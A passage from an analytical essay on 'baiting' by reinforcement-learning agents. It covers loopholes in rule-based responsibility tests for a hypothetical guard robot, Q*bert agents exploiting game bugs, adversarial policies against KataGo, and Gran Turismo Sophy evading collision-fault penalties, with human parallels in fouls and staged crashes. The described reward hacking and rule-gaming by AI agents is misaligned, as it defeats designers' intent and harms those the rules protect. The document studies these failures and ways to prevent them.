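However, this tram can reach its destination after waiting only by speeding, whereas the guard can still hold back after an attack. This difference causes trouble because the method values the open gate on the assumption that the guard will do its best to comply later, so opening the gate carries no expected charge. Violations and charges are then tied at zero, and Lex chooses by reward. But the reward estimate comes from ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the most rewarding action will follow, so it includes the bonus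 for restraining the attacker.

If the guard follows these rules as Alcaraz states them, it will open the gate because it expects the bonus. When someone attacks, it will refuse to use force because that would count against it. With the earlier figures, it expects 2.6 points a night with the gate open but averages −13, because it loses 20 points' worth of stock on six nights in ten. With the gate shut, it would not be responsible for attacks, could defend itself and would average 0.6. The tram in the sixth case behaves similarly under Lex, waiting at the busy stop and then keeping to the speed limit. This does little harm because the tram can shorten its next stop to make up the time. A designer could probably fix the problem by estimating reward only over the actions that the higher criteria allow.

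Lex-O has a different loophole. Suppose the guard has two goals: taking in a delivery and capturing intruders. The delivery can come at noon, when nobody attacks, or at midnight, when someone surely will. Both times are equally good for the delivery, and the guard could take it in at midnight without using force. As Alcaraz defines it, Lex-O therefore excuses the guard for anything that follows from the midnight delivery. The guard will choose midnight because it can achieve both goals then. Alcaraz's second excuse would not cover this, since the guard could have taken the delivery without triggering the exception. But none of his six cases includes a second goal that the agent can reach either with or without triggering the exception.

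### An attacker who chooses

In all six cases, the exception arises mechanically. Something blocks the road, or the tram waits and is late. Alcaraz's worlds are deterministic, so each action has a single known result. An attack, however, depends on the attacker's decision, which the test can represent only as a probability attached to the guard's actions.

When outcomes are probabilistic, the test holds the guard responsible for far too much. Suppose the floodlight would cut the chance of an attack from 10 to 2 percent. A guard that shuts the gate but leaves the floodlight off has failed to take the safest action, so it is responsible if anyone attacks. It would be responsible even if the floodlight cut the chance only to 9.9 percent. By the same standard, someone who walks home along the second-safest street is responsible for being mugged and may not fight back. Alcaraz suggests exploring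 other definitions of responsibility, some of which may suit the law better.

The guard also has to estimate these chances from experience. If it has tried two equally safe actions on 1,000 nights each, and someone attacks on about 10 percent of nights, its estimates for the two will typically differ by a percentage point or so through luck. The guard then counts as responsible if it takes the action that looks worse.

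A margin of tolerance for each action would help, but the designer would also have to limit the total across actions. Alcaraz mentions a version of the ranking that accepts actions slightly below the best, to deal with chance in less predictable worlds, and a designer could allow a similar margin in the test of responsibility. Suppose that margin is 5 percentage points. The guard can leave a lamp broken, which raises the chance of an attack by 4 percentage points, and then leave a crate in view, which raises it by another 4. If an attack is worth a reward of 6 to the guard, each lapse adds 0.24 to its expected reward, and neither lapse alone is large enough to make it responsible.

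Attackers could also exploit the test. Suppose burglars discover that the guard won't use force after doing something that made an attack more likely. They could then choose to attack only on nights when the guard has turned off the floodlight to save power. The guard will learn that turning off the light raises the risk, so under the test it will count as responsible for these attacks and lose its permission to defend itself. A person would probably blame the burglars, because they decided to attack and the guard was only saving power.

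The test fails in the other direction when two agents work together. Alcaraz notes that agents might trigger exceptions for each other, and that his method covers only exceptions an agent triggers for itself. Suppose the guards of two neighboring warehouses each earn a bonus for repelling attacks, and each guard's robot sometimes rams the other's fence. Nothing either guard did in its own yard raised its risk of attack, so the test finds neither responsible for the attack it repelled, and both collect the bonus.

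## What game-playing agents have learned: Q*bert, adversarial policies and Gran Turismo

Neither Alcaraz's tests nor the Pac-Man experiments had an opponent that reacted to the agent. In the Atari game Q*bert, one enemy follows the player, and in 2018 researchers reported that an agent had learned to lead this enemy off the edge of the board and collect the points for killing it. This is a very easy case of baiting. Agents in other games have learned to make stronger opponents blunder, and a racing agent repeatedly got around rules about who had caused a crash.

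### The lure in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on eight Atari games with an *evolution strategy*. Unlike Q-learning, this method does not estimate the value of each action. It makes many randomly altered copies of a neural network, has each copy play a game, and moves the network toward the copies that scored best. Each round used 798 copies, and the 50 best determined the next network:

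$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's 1.7 million adjustable numbers, $\epsilon_j$ is the random change made to the copy ranked $j$-th, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The weights $w_j$ depend only on rank. The best copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight and the 50th about 0.02 percent.

One agent trained on Q*bert waited until the enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy jumped after it and died, and the agent got the points. The agent repeated this cycle instead of completing the first level.

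Chrabaszcz and colleagues first reported that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one. They corrected this in the later conference version, explaining that the lure exploits a known bug and that, for some reason, the game does not count the jump as a lost life. The agent therefore gave up nothing by baiting the enemy except time it could have spent finishing the level. In the guard example's terms, $c$ was close to zero, so even a small gain from the enemy's pursuit would have made the lure worthwhile.

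Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how many of their training runs ended in luring, so it could have been only one. They made 18 runs per game, three at their main setting and three at each of five other values for the number of copies that shape the next network.

The same experiments produced a second exploit, which attracted press coverage and is easy to confuse with the lure. After finishing the first level of Q*bert in a particular way, an agent hopped apparently at random, the platforms began to blink, and its score rose to nearly a million. This happened in 8 of 30 test games with the same network. The exploit relied on a previously unknown scoring bug and did not depend on an enemy, so it is not baiting. It probably explains why the best run averaged about 263,000 points while the other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000, so the high average is not evidence that luring earned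 many points.

An agent playing Alien, another of the games, was in a situation closer to the guard's. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies enter the game and earned points by killing them as they appeared. The enemies would have come anyway, so the agent moved toward the fights without causing more of them. It did not detect when its invincibility ran out.

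### Why the lure was easy to learn

The lure fits the definition of baiting because the agent's position and timing caused the enemy to jump to its death, and the agent did this for the points that followed. Unlike the guard, though, the agent did not turn a peaceful party into an attacker, since the enemy was already chasing it. The game also had no rule against killing enemies, so the agent gained points rather than permission to attack.

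Q*bert lacked most of what makes baiting hard to learn. The enemy followed the agent every time and never learned from earlier deaths. The agent needed only one well-timed jump, and it got the points almost at once. A new enemy always arrived, so the agent could repeat the trick until the game reached its limit of 25,000 steps.

The training method, an evolution strategy, probably helped as well. Each copy of the network follows one fixed policy for a whole game, so if a random change makes a copy jump at the right moment, it will tend to do so each time the situation recurs and earn many kills. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions might make the jump once, earn one kill and then not try it again for a long time. The evolution strategy also ranks copies by their total score, so late points count as much as early ones.

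In comments quoted in Alphr's _AI learns to cheat at Q*bert_, the researchers said they suspected that one copy had found the scoring bug by chance, scored far above the others and made the next network more like itself, so that more and more copies found the bug. They said such a bug might be extremely hard to discover with standard reinforcement learning if reaching it looked like a waste of time or meant losing a life.

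That argument applies less to the lure, because the points come right after the jump, so ordinary reinforcement learning could plausibly have found it too. Evolution strategies are not reliably better at exploring, either. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs converged on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Still, the lure shows that training can find a bait without anyone suggesting it, at least when the bait is short, has little downside and is rewarded immediately.

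### Making a fixed opponent fail

A trained opponent, especially one that has practiced against many versions of its rivals, might be harder to manipulate than an Atari enemy that follows a few lines of code. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The runner had learned through *self-play*, in which agents practice against current or earlier versions of the agents they train with. The runners and the other agents that would be attacked trained this way for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

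Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, using PPO and a reward that depended only on who won. The new blocker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position instead of blocking, and the runner then usually fell over too, although the blocker never touched it. The researchers call such an opponent an *adversarial policy*.

Freezing the victim turns a game between two agents into an ordinary learning problem for one:

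$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad \text{where } a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action, which the victim's fixed policy $\pi_\nu$ chooses. Because this policy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment to the adversary. Similarly, a guard that trains against burglars with fixed habits can learn what makes them attack in the same way it learns how its robot turns.

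The researchers also tested a runner that could not see the blocker, replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a constant. They fine-tuned another runner against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned against both | 57% | about 10% |

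When the runner couldn't see, it did worse against a normal blocker but was almost immune to the adversary. The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. An agent feigning weakness would also have to influence what its attacker perceives.

Adversaries did better when the victim had more to observe. They won much more often in sumo matches between humanoids, whose bodies have more joints for the opponent to track, than in matches between four-legged robots. By the same logic, a guard would have fewer ways to mislead a burglar who looks only at the gate than one who also watches the lights and the robot.

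### Blunders by a superhuman player

Go provides a harder test because the best programs play far better than any person and look ahead before they move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A new adversary would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength and learned little, so the researchers trained it first against an early version and moved to a stronger one each time it won often enough. A similar schedule could get a new guard past the stage at which it only learns to avoid fights.

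The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing time used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against a version that did not look ahead. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary, which instead led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

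"Visits" measure how far KataGo looks ahead, and it is already superhuman at a few thousand per move. The ring attack won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72 percent when it used 10 million. Yet amateurs can easily beat the adversary, because it does not play Go well in general.

The adversary wins because KataGo fails to defend the ring, not because KataGo attacks the small group of the adversary's stones inside it, though that group makes the attack look a bit like baiting. No rule in Go or the robot games forbids a move until the other side attacks, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. These experiments therefore do not test whether an agent would seek an attack to use a permission or earn a bonus. They support the narrower claim that training can find behavior that makes even a very strong fixed opponent act against its own interests.

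During its search, the adversary could also query KataGo's network for the move it would make in any position, an advantage that a guard might lack. A guard would need a good simulation of a burglar to plan this way. Amateurs aren't fooled by a trick that beats KataGo, so a bait that works on simulated burglars may well fail on real ones. Tricks can transfer, though, since human experts learned the ring attack and beat several superhuman programs with it.

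### Retraining the victim

An attacker that learns from its mistakes should eventually stop taking the bait. Fine-tuning protected the runner against the original adversary, but Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners, which won at least as often as the first had. The new adversaries changed tactics and tripped the runner by lying flat on the ground, so the retraining may have removed the confusion that the first adversary exploited.

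The Go researchers pursued this question much further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They tested versions of KataGo that had practiced on positions from the ring attack. They also ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The table shows how new adversaries did against each version.

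| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| After practice on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version, against a new type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| After further practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Same version, against the adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |

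Each version reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from the first eight, but it still often lost to new ones. Training one of these new adversaries took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most successful attacks still used a ring of stones, with small differences in its shape or in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, but KataGo's defense did not carry over from one variation to the next.

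Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer* to see whether the network's design caused the weakness. The new program reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to ring attacks. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions that expose its errors.

This weakens the argument that baiting will end once attackers learn. Intruders who had learned to distrust an open gate might still fall for a slightly different lure, and a guard in training would have a reason to find it. Still, adversaries generally won less often against retrained versions that looked far ahead, and they needed more training to succeed. Each adversary also trained against a frozen victim, so these results don't cover attackers that keep learning while the guard trains.

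Practice against a wider range of opponents may help more. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against groups of up to 80 opponents. In a laser tag game, an adversary needed more training to beat agents that had practiced against larger groups. But training against $n$ opponents takes $n + 1$ times as much computing as the same number of steps of self-play.

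Their other game is closer to guarding. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. A defender trained against a frozen aggressor earned almost twice the average return of one trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave suggest that such a defender can move in ways that mislead the aggressor. But the method worked only when the researchers gave the two agents a channel to signal each other, which increased what the aggressor had to observe. This defender also lost reward whenever the aggressor did better, so it learned to misdirect an aggressor that was already coming and had no motive to invite an attack.

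*PATROL*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), aims for a defense with a mathematical guarantee. It searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player a minimum average result, whatever its opponent does. The researchers prove that their method approaches such a policy in the long run. But a guard with a defense bonus and a burglar are not in that kind of game, because both can gain on average from the same fight. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case where baiting is most attractive.

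Guo and colleagues tested their method in several games, including the strategy game StarCraft II. They also describe an earlier attack that rewards the adversary for making the victim act differently than it would have without the adversary. This reward made the attack much more successful. A designer who gave a guard a similar reward, perhaps to encourage it to deter intruders, would be training it to influence them in general. The rest of its reward would determine whether it repelled or attracted them. There are also attacks on StarCraft II agents, but whether an adversary won by luring its opponent's units can't be determined from a win rate alone. The clearest relevant behavior in that game is still the one described earlier, where agents let damaged enemies recover so that they could damage them again.

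*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained agent fails, without training an adversary. A designer could use such a search to find out which baits a simulated burglar would take before training a guard against him. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks made through a neutral agent in settings with more than two parties. A guard could similarly use a third party as part of the bait, for example by having a delivery driver leave the gate open.

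### Blame on the racetrack

Unlike these games, car racing has a rule about fault. Sony AI had to turn that rule into numbers when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for the racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. In serious races, human judges called stewards review collisions and penalize drivers who behaved badly. The game signaled to the agent when it had touched another car, but not who was to blame.

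The developers first penalized every collision. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022), in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, report that the agent sometimes braked too early around other cars or gave way when they came close. When the penalty was very large, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone. This made sense because the agent also lost points for collisions that other drivers caused.

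The developers then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labeled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based on those examples and on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found some way to hit other cars without a penalty. About a week before its first public race in July 2021, the agent was ramming opponents out of the way and blocking them aggressively, and experienced test drivers said the stewards would disqualify it.

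*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern. When the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents "much too aggressive". A more accurate rule can make agents more aggressive because it removes the penalty for many collisions that weren't the agent's fault, while the agent concentrates on at-fault collisions that the rule still misses.

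The final version combined a penalty for any contact with extra penalties for behavior that was probably the agent's fault.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever is to blame | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent hits a car that is ahead of it | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision, on one very fast track only | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve, unless a car hit it from behind | Fixed |

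The penalty for a rear-end collision thus quadruples when the speed difference doubles. MacAlpine and colleagues credit the small penalty for any collision with closing the loopholes, since it left no kind of contact unpenalized. The other two penalties let them punish clear faults heavily without making the agent avoid all contact. When the researchers removed the collision penalties from the final setup in controlled comparisons, the agents became notably more aggressive.

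The agents still committed fouls. In the July 2021 event, they received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. The humans won by 86 points to 70. In the October rematch, the agents won by 104 to 52. On the fast track, where most of the incidents happened, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. By then the developers had also enlarged the networks and improved the training opponents, so the training penalties alone can't explain the better result.

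Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the hardest part of the project. It also describes research from 2025 in which language models wrote reward functions from instructions such as to drive fast and avoid collisions. The resulting agents could compete with Sophy. But an instruction to avoid collisions does not specify who is at fault when one happens, so the agents' competitive driving is not evidence that a language model could write a good rule for assigning fault.

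A small penalty regardless of fault would also work against baiting. Suppose the guard with a bonus of 10 loses $k$ points in every fight, whoever started it. The value of an attack falls from 6 to $6 - k$, and opening the gate pays only if

$$0.5\,(6 - k) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k < 4$$

The guard will therefore keep the gate shut if the penalty $k$ is more than 4. It will still defend the stock as long as $k$ is below 26, because standing aside lowers its reward by 20. If the agent loses no reward by baiting, as with the jump off the platform, the penalty would have to be at least 6. Above 6, each attack lowers the guard's reward, so the guard will avoid attacks, but a penalty of 7 makes an attack worth only −1, which should not make it very timid.

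Ramming and blocking are different from baiting. Neither MacAlpine and colleagues nor Wurman and colleagues describe an agent that got other drivers to hit it. Aggressive blocking is closest to baiting, since the agent puts itself in the path of a driver who is trying to pass. If that driver then runs into it, the driver may well be at fault under a fault rule. But the agent was apparently trying to keep its place, and it would have done just as well if the other driver had backed off.

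The game did allow real baiting. Wurman and colleagues note that in racing, one player's poor choice can get another penalized. If a driver brakes a little early before a corner, the car behind may hit him and take the blame. The researchers worried about this because human drivers do it by accident and their agent might be the car behind. But an agent in front could brake early on purpose. Under the final penalty rules, it would receive only the small penalty that applied to any collision, and if the car behind lost control, the agent would also earn reward for pulling away.

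Several things could explain why no such trick appeared, or why nobody reported one. Being hit at high speed can make the agent lose control too. Stewards issued their penalties by hand, so the agent probably had little chance during training to learn that drawing a foul slows a rival down. The agent also discounted later rewards heavily. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.9896, a reward ten seconds away counted about 35 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away about 0.2 percent. A rival's penalty that took effect half a lap later would hardly have counted. Consistent with this, the agent fought to pass opponents who were about to serve a penalty, when a human driver would have waited for them to slow down.

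Agents rewarded for causing crashes can learn to cause collisions that look like someone else's fault. Czempin and Gleave describe a 2021 study in which Kuutti and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make a self-driving car crash. The vehicles succeeded even when the researchers restricted them to collisions that the self-driving car could have prevented. Sophy, by contrast, was rewarded for racing well. The study therefore suggests that agents can exploit a fault rule, but not that an ordinary driving agent would.

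Sophy's designers did close off another way of profiting from opponents. They gave the agent a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars, which might have taught it to let a rival past and overtake him again. The bonus for each rival was

$$d - d'$$

where $d$ is how far ahead of the agent the rival was and $d'$ is how far ahead he is one step later, with negative numbers for a rival who is behind. If the agent turns a gap of 10 meters into a lead of 10, it gains 20 points before weighting. If the rival then turns it back, the agent loses 20. Wurman and colleagues included the loss precisely to prevent such loops. The potential-based bonus described earlier cancels out in much the same way.

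### The opponents an agent trains with

Sophy's fair driving depended on its training opponents as well as on penalties. MacAlpine and colleagues trained five agents from scratch against each of three sets of opponents, then raced them against the October version. Agents that had met only the game's built-in drivers, which behave much the same way every time, had middling scores and caused many collisions. Agents that had trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and were not competitive. Agents that had trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents, which the developers had selected by hand, did best on both counts.

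Wurman and colleagues also had to arrange some situations, because an agent can't practice certain skills unless its opponents happen to cooperate. They call this the *exposure problem*. To overtake by using another car's slipstream, for example, the agent needs an opponent directly ahead on a long straight, which may not happen once in a whole race. The researchers set up such moments repeatedly until the agent had learned what to do.

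An agent also has to meet opponents it can bait before it can learn baiting, so the designer's choice of opponents could matter as much as the penalties. A guard trained only against violent intruders might learn to avoid everyone. If many of the intruders were hesitant and attacked only when the gate was open, the guard would get frequent practice at tempting them.

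## What people do when being attacked pays: drawn fouls, staged crashes and force by officers

Basketball players, drivers and armed officers sometimes work under rules that give them an advantage when another person hits or threatens them. Their behavior is evidence on whether people invite attacks when they gain from being attacked, even if the other side can think and learn. It also shows how well a judge can tell an invited attack from an uninvited one, which matters for any rule that denies the defense exception to a guard that provoked the fight. Sport provides the most detailed evidence because referees judge contact many times a game, in public and on film.

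### Drawing a foul in basketball

When a defender fouls a player who is shooting, the shooter gets free throws, which are unguarded shots worth one point each. They compensate him for the shot the foul spoiled. But a good free-throw shooter can expect more points from them than from an ordinary shot, so he may gain overall from being hit.

Washington Square News' *New season, new rules, new era for the NBA?* (2021) describes how James Harden, who specialized in drawing fouls, would get in front of a defender and stop abruptly so that the defender ran into him. He averaged over 10 free throws a game from 2014–15 to 2019–20, in large part through moves like this. In CBS Sports' *NBA offense has plummeted to start 2021-22 season* (2021), Draymond Green, one of the league's best defenders, complained about opponents who grabbed a defender and were awarded the foul.

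Harden's stop is baiting because he arranges real contact, which the defender would rather have avoided, to get free throws. The guard's robot does much the same when it parks in the only gap in the fence.

Some invented numbers show when such a move pays. Suppose an ordinary attempt brings a shooter 1 point on average and two free throws bring him 1.8. If he throws himself at the defender and the referee calls nothing, his shot is a poor one, worth 0.3. If $w$ is the chance that the referee calls a foul on the defender, the move pays when

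$$1.8w + 0.3(1-w) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.47$$

The shooter therefore needs the call about half the time. Whether he gets it depends on the referees' habits, which players can learn and a league can change.

### The NBA's change of 2021

Before the 2021–22 season, the NBA told referees to change how they treated "overt, abrupt or abnormal non-basketball moves" (quoted in Chowdhary's student analysis of free throws). Referees would now call an offensive foul on the shooter, or call nothing if the contact was marginal (Kinkead, 2021).

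In the example, calling an offensive foul matters less than withholding the free throws. If referees call the foul on one attempt in five, the shooter gets 0 instead of 0.3 on those attempts, and the chance of a favorable call that he needs rises only from 47 to 51 percent. Offensive fouls also count toward the limit at which he must leave the game. Refusing to reward the move lowers $w$, and the move is no longer worthwhile once $w$ drops below the threshold.

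Free throws fell at once, from an average of 21.8 per team per game in 2020–21, according to the sports site Defector, to 19.5 in the first six days of the new season. NBC Sports (2021) reported the latter as the lowest figure in the league's history. Slightly later, Stadium Astro (2021) put the average at 19.6, about 10 percent below the previous season. Bleacher Report found that each team was taking 1.8 fewer free throws and 1.4 more ordinary shots per game.

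These numbers don't show that players stopped trying to draw fouls. Free throws would have fallen and shots would have risen in the same way if shooters had thrown themselves at defenders as often as before and referees had not called those fouls. Only a count of the moves could separate a change in players from a change in referees. Chowdhary notes that the league had also begun to allow more aggressive defense. Free throws were already in a long decline. Defector pointed out that the 11 seasons with the fewest free throws per game had all come in the previous 11 years.

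Later figures are no easier to interpret. Basketball Reference's *NBA & ABA Year-by-Year Leaders and Records for Free Throw Attempts* gives the highest average by any one player in each season.

| Season | Player | Free throws attempted per game |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | James Harden | 11.76 |
| 2020–21 | Joel Embiid | 10.75 |
| 2021–22 | Joel Embiid | 11.81 |
| 2022–23 | Giannis Antetokounmpo | 12.25 |
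| 2023–24 | Giannis Antetokounmpo | 10.71 |
| 2024–25 | Giannis Antetokounmpo | 10.55 |

Embiid attempted about one more free throw per game in the first season under the new instructions than in the season before. He and Antetokounmpo are big men who play close to the basket, where defenders routinely foul them, so the change may have barely affected them. Basketball Reference's *NBA Team Regular Season Records for Opponent Free Throw Attempts* lists the teams that allowed the fewest free throw attempts per game since 1970–71. The top three are all from 2023–24 and 2024–25, led by the Boston Celtics with 17.34.

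Referees can also make fewer calls for reasons unrelated to baiting. Tom the Finder's *The NBA's bizarre free-throw drought continues*, written in March 2024, reports that calls for defensive three seconds, a penalty for standing too long under the basket, had dropped from 0.309 per 100 possessions in December to 0.136. A shooter can't win that call by running into someone, so the free-throw drought of the same months probably had more to do with how referees were officiating than with how shooters were behaving.

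The new instructions may have cost players some genuine fouls. Harden attempted only nine free throws in his first three games, after averaging 7.3 a game the year before. His coach, Steve Nash, said Harden had become the poster boy for the change and was losing calls on real fouls. Fox Sports' *As NBA watches non-basketball moves, numbers dip a bit* reported that Trae Young, who had made more free throws than anyone the previous season, also worried about overlooked fouls. Nash and Young both had an interest in saying so, and three games is a tiny sample. Still, a judge who relies on how a move looks, or on a player's reputation, will make this kind of error. A guard known for leaving gates open could similarly lose its right to defend itself even when it had done nothing wrong.

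### Penalizing the flop

A *flop* is a fall or flail that exaggerates or invents contact to get a foul call. Starting in the 2023–24 season, NBA referees could call a technical foul for flopping, which gave the other team one free throw but did not lead to an ejection, according to On3's *NBA Board of Governors approves in-game penalty for flopping*. The league made the rule permanent in July 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *NBA implements permanent flopping penalty* (2024).

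Flops are hard to judge because the best floppers embellish contact that really happened, as NBC Sports observed before the trial. NESN (2023) reported two flopping penalties within about a minute in the fourth quarter of an October 2023 game between the Celtics and the New York Knicks. The second was on Jalen Brunson, who went down after a three-point shot with Jayson Tatum defending. The referees later acknowledged that the players' feet had touched. According to Uproxx (2023), the correct call would have given Brunson's team three free throws and the ball, but Tatum got a free throw instead. The error may have been worth four points in a game that ended 108–104. Brunson was fouled and also exaggerated his fall, so a referee who had to choose between "flop" and "foul" could not fully describe the play.

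Referees seldom use the penalty. Fox News cites unofficial logs that recorded about 26 flopping technicals in 2023–24. FMS Newsletter's *STOP THE FLOP*, also unofficial, counts 84 in a later season, apparently 2025–26, or about five in any one team's 82 games. If there were only one flop per game, referees would be penalizing about one in 16. The penalty gives the other team at most one point, or about 0.06 points per flop on average. With free throws worth 1.8 points, a flop would gain the player's team points on average, despite the penalty, if it fooled the referee more than about 3.5 percent of the time, provided the player gave up nothing else by falling over.

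### Diving in football

Researchers have measured football's version, the dive, much more carefully. In *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, David, Condon and colleagues (2011) reviewed ten televised matches from each of six professional leagues, using replays from several angles. One observer classified a fall as a dive if the player mimicked the effects of a tackle after little or no contact. The classifications hardly changed when the observer rechecked ten falls from every match, which shows that they were consistent but doesn't prove that they were right.

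| | Dives | Falls caused by a tackle |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 60 matches | 169 | 2,633 |
| Referee gave a free kick for the fall | 33% | 45% |
| Referee gave a free kick against the player who fell | 0 | 7 |
| Referee showed the player who fell a yellow card | 0 | 2 |

Dives made up 6 percent of falls. Referees gave free kicks for 33 percent of dives and 45 percent of falls from real tackles. That gap probably understates how well referees tell the two apart, because many tackles are legal and deserve no free kick. Referees punished none of the divers, and the few players they did punish for diving had really been tackled.

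Players dived where diving was worth most. Adjusting for zone size, they dived about twice as often in the zone nearest the opponents' goal as in any zone in their own half. A foul near the opponents' goal can earn a penalty, and so a likely goal, while a player who falls near his own goal and gets no call may let the other side score. Dives were also more frequent when the score was level than when the diver's team was ahead or behind, although teams may spend more of a match level.

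Players dived more close to the goal, although referees rewarded a smaller share of dives there. This is what one would expect from players who respond to expected return, the chance of a call multiplied by its value, whether they calculate it or just repeat what has worked. If a call is half as likely near the goal but worth five times as much, diving there has two and a half times the expected return. David and colleagues instead took the pattern as a sign that players ignored their chances of success.

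The six leagues ranked in exactly the same order by number of dives and by share of dives rewarded. Chance alone would produce such a match one time in 720. The obvious explanation is that players dive more where referees are more easily fooled. But skilled divers could also fool referees more often, which would produce the same ranking, and ten matches per league can't show which came first.

Referees did better from close up, assuming that they spend most of the match near the middle of the pitch. They rewarded a clearly smaller share of dives than of tackles there, but not farther away. So they were weakest around the goals, where the most was at stake. Distance may not be the only reason, since a referee may hesitate to make any call that could decide the match. *Testing the Effects of a Preceding Self-Control Task on Decision-Making*, a study of football referees, notes that very few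 systematic experiments have tested how accurately referees detect deception.

Footballers also seem to feign injury more when it benefits their team. Play that has stopped can't resume while a player is injured, so a team happy with the score gains from each stoppage. Derbyshire, Angel and Bushell (2016), in *When Pain Brings Gain*, reviewed 183 matches from the Premier League and two international tournaments. In the last 15 minutes, teams that benefited from stoppages had significantly more minor injuries than teams that did not. The researchers also interviewed seven players and three managers, and some of the players admitted to feigning.

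A dive, however, fakes an attack, while baiting provokes a real one. A good replay can show that no one touched a diver, but it would also confirm that the defender ran into Harden. Contact can also be real without having caused the fall. Sabag, Lidor and colleagues, in *To dive or not to dive in the penalty area?*, asked expert referees to review 339 falls in the Israeli first division, all of which followed physical contact, and to classify each as a knockdown by the defender, a dive or a stumble. A warehouse owner can catch a guard robot that reports imaginary attacks by checking the footage for a blow, but to catch one that baits, the owner has to look at what the robot did before the blow.

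### Crashes from behind

Some insurance fraudsters get other drivers to hit them. In a staged "crash for cash" collision, the fraudster pulls in front of a stranger and brakes hard without needing to, sometimes after disabling his brake lights. The car behind runs into him, and he claims for the damage and often for a neck injury that a doctor can't easily confirm or rule out.

The fraudster profits because insurers and courts usually start by presuming that the driver behind was at fault, since drivers are supposed to keep enough distance to stop. That presumption is easy to apply and right in most ordinary accidents. The fraudster exploits it much as a driver in Gran Turismo could exploit the stewards by braking early.

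A staged crash is closer to baiting than a dive is, because the collision really happens. But unlike someone who attacks the guard's warehouse, the victim never decides to hit anyone. He fails to stop in time, so the fraudster needs to predict his reactions but not his motives.

The driver behind can usually rebut the presumption of fault with evidence, which may include dashboard camera footage of the empty road ahead of the car that braked. Photographs taken after the crash would show only the damage. Insurers can also reduce the payoff. A driver who receives no more than the cost of repairing his car gains nothing from the crash, but he may make a large profit if he is also paid for an injury that nobody can verify. The injury claim resembles a defense bonus that depends on the guard's own report.

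### Officers in the path of a vehicle

The law generally deals with baiting in fights between people through the *initial-aggressor rule*. Someone who starts a fight generally can't claim self-defense in it, unless he clearly withdraws or the other person answers a minor attack with deadly force. Someone who provokes an attack as a pretext for violence usually loses the claim altogether. The rule fits a guard that rams a trespasser much better than one that leaves a gate open, because leaving a gate open isn't an attack.

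It also fits police work poorly, because officers start confrontations as part of the job. They get no bonus for being attacked, but an attack may allow them to use force they otherwise could not.

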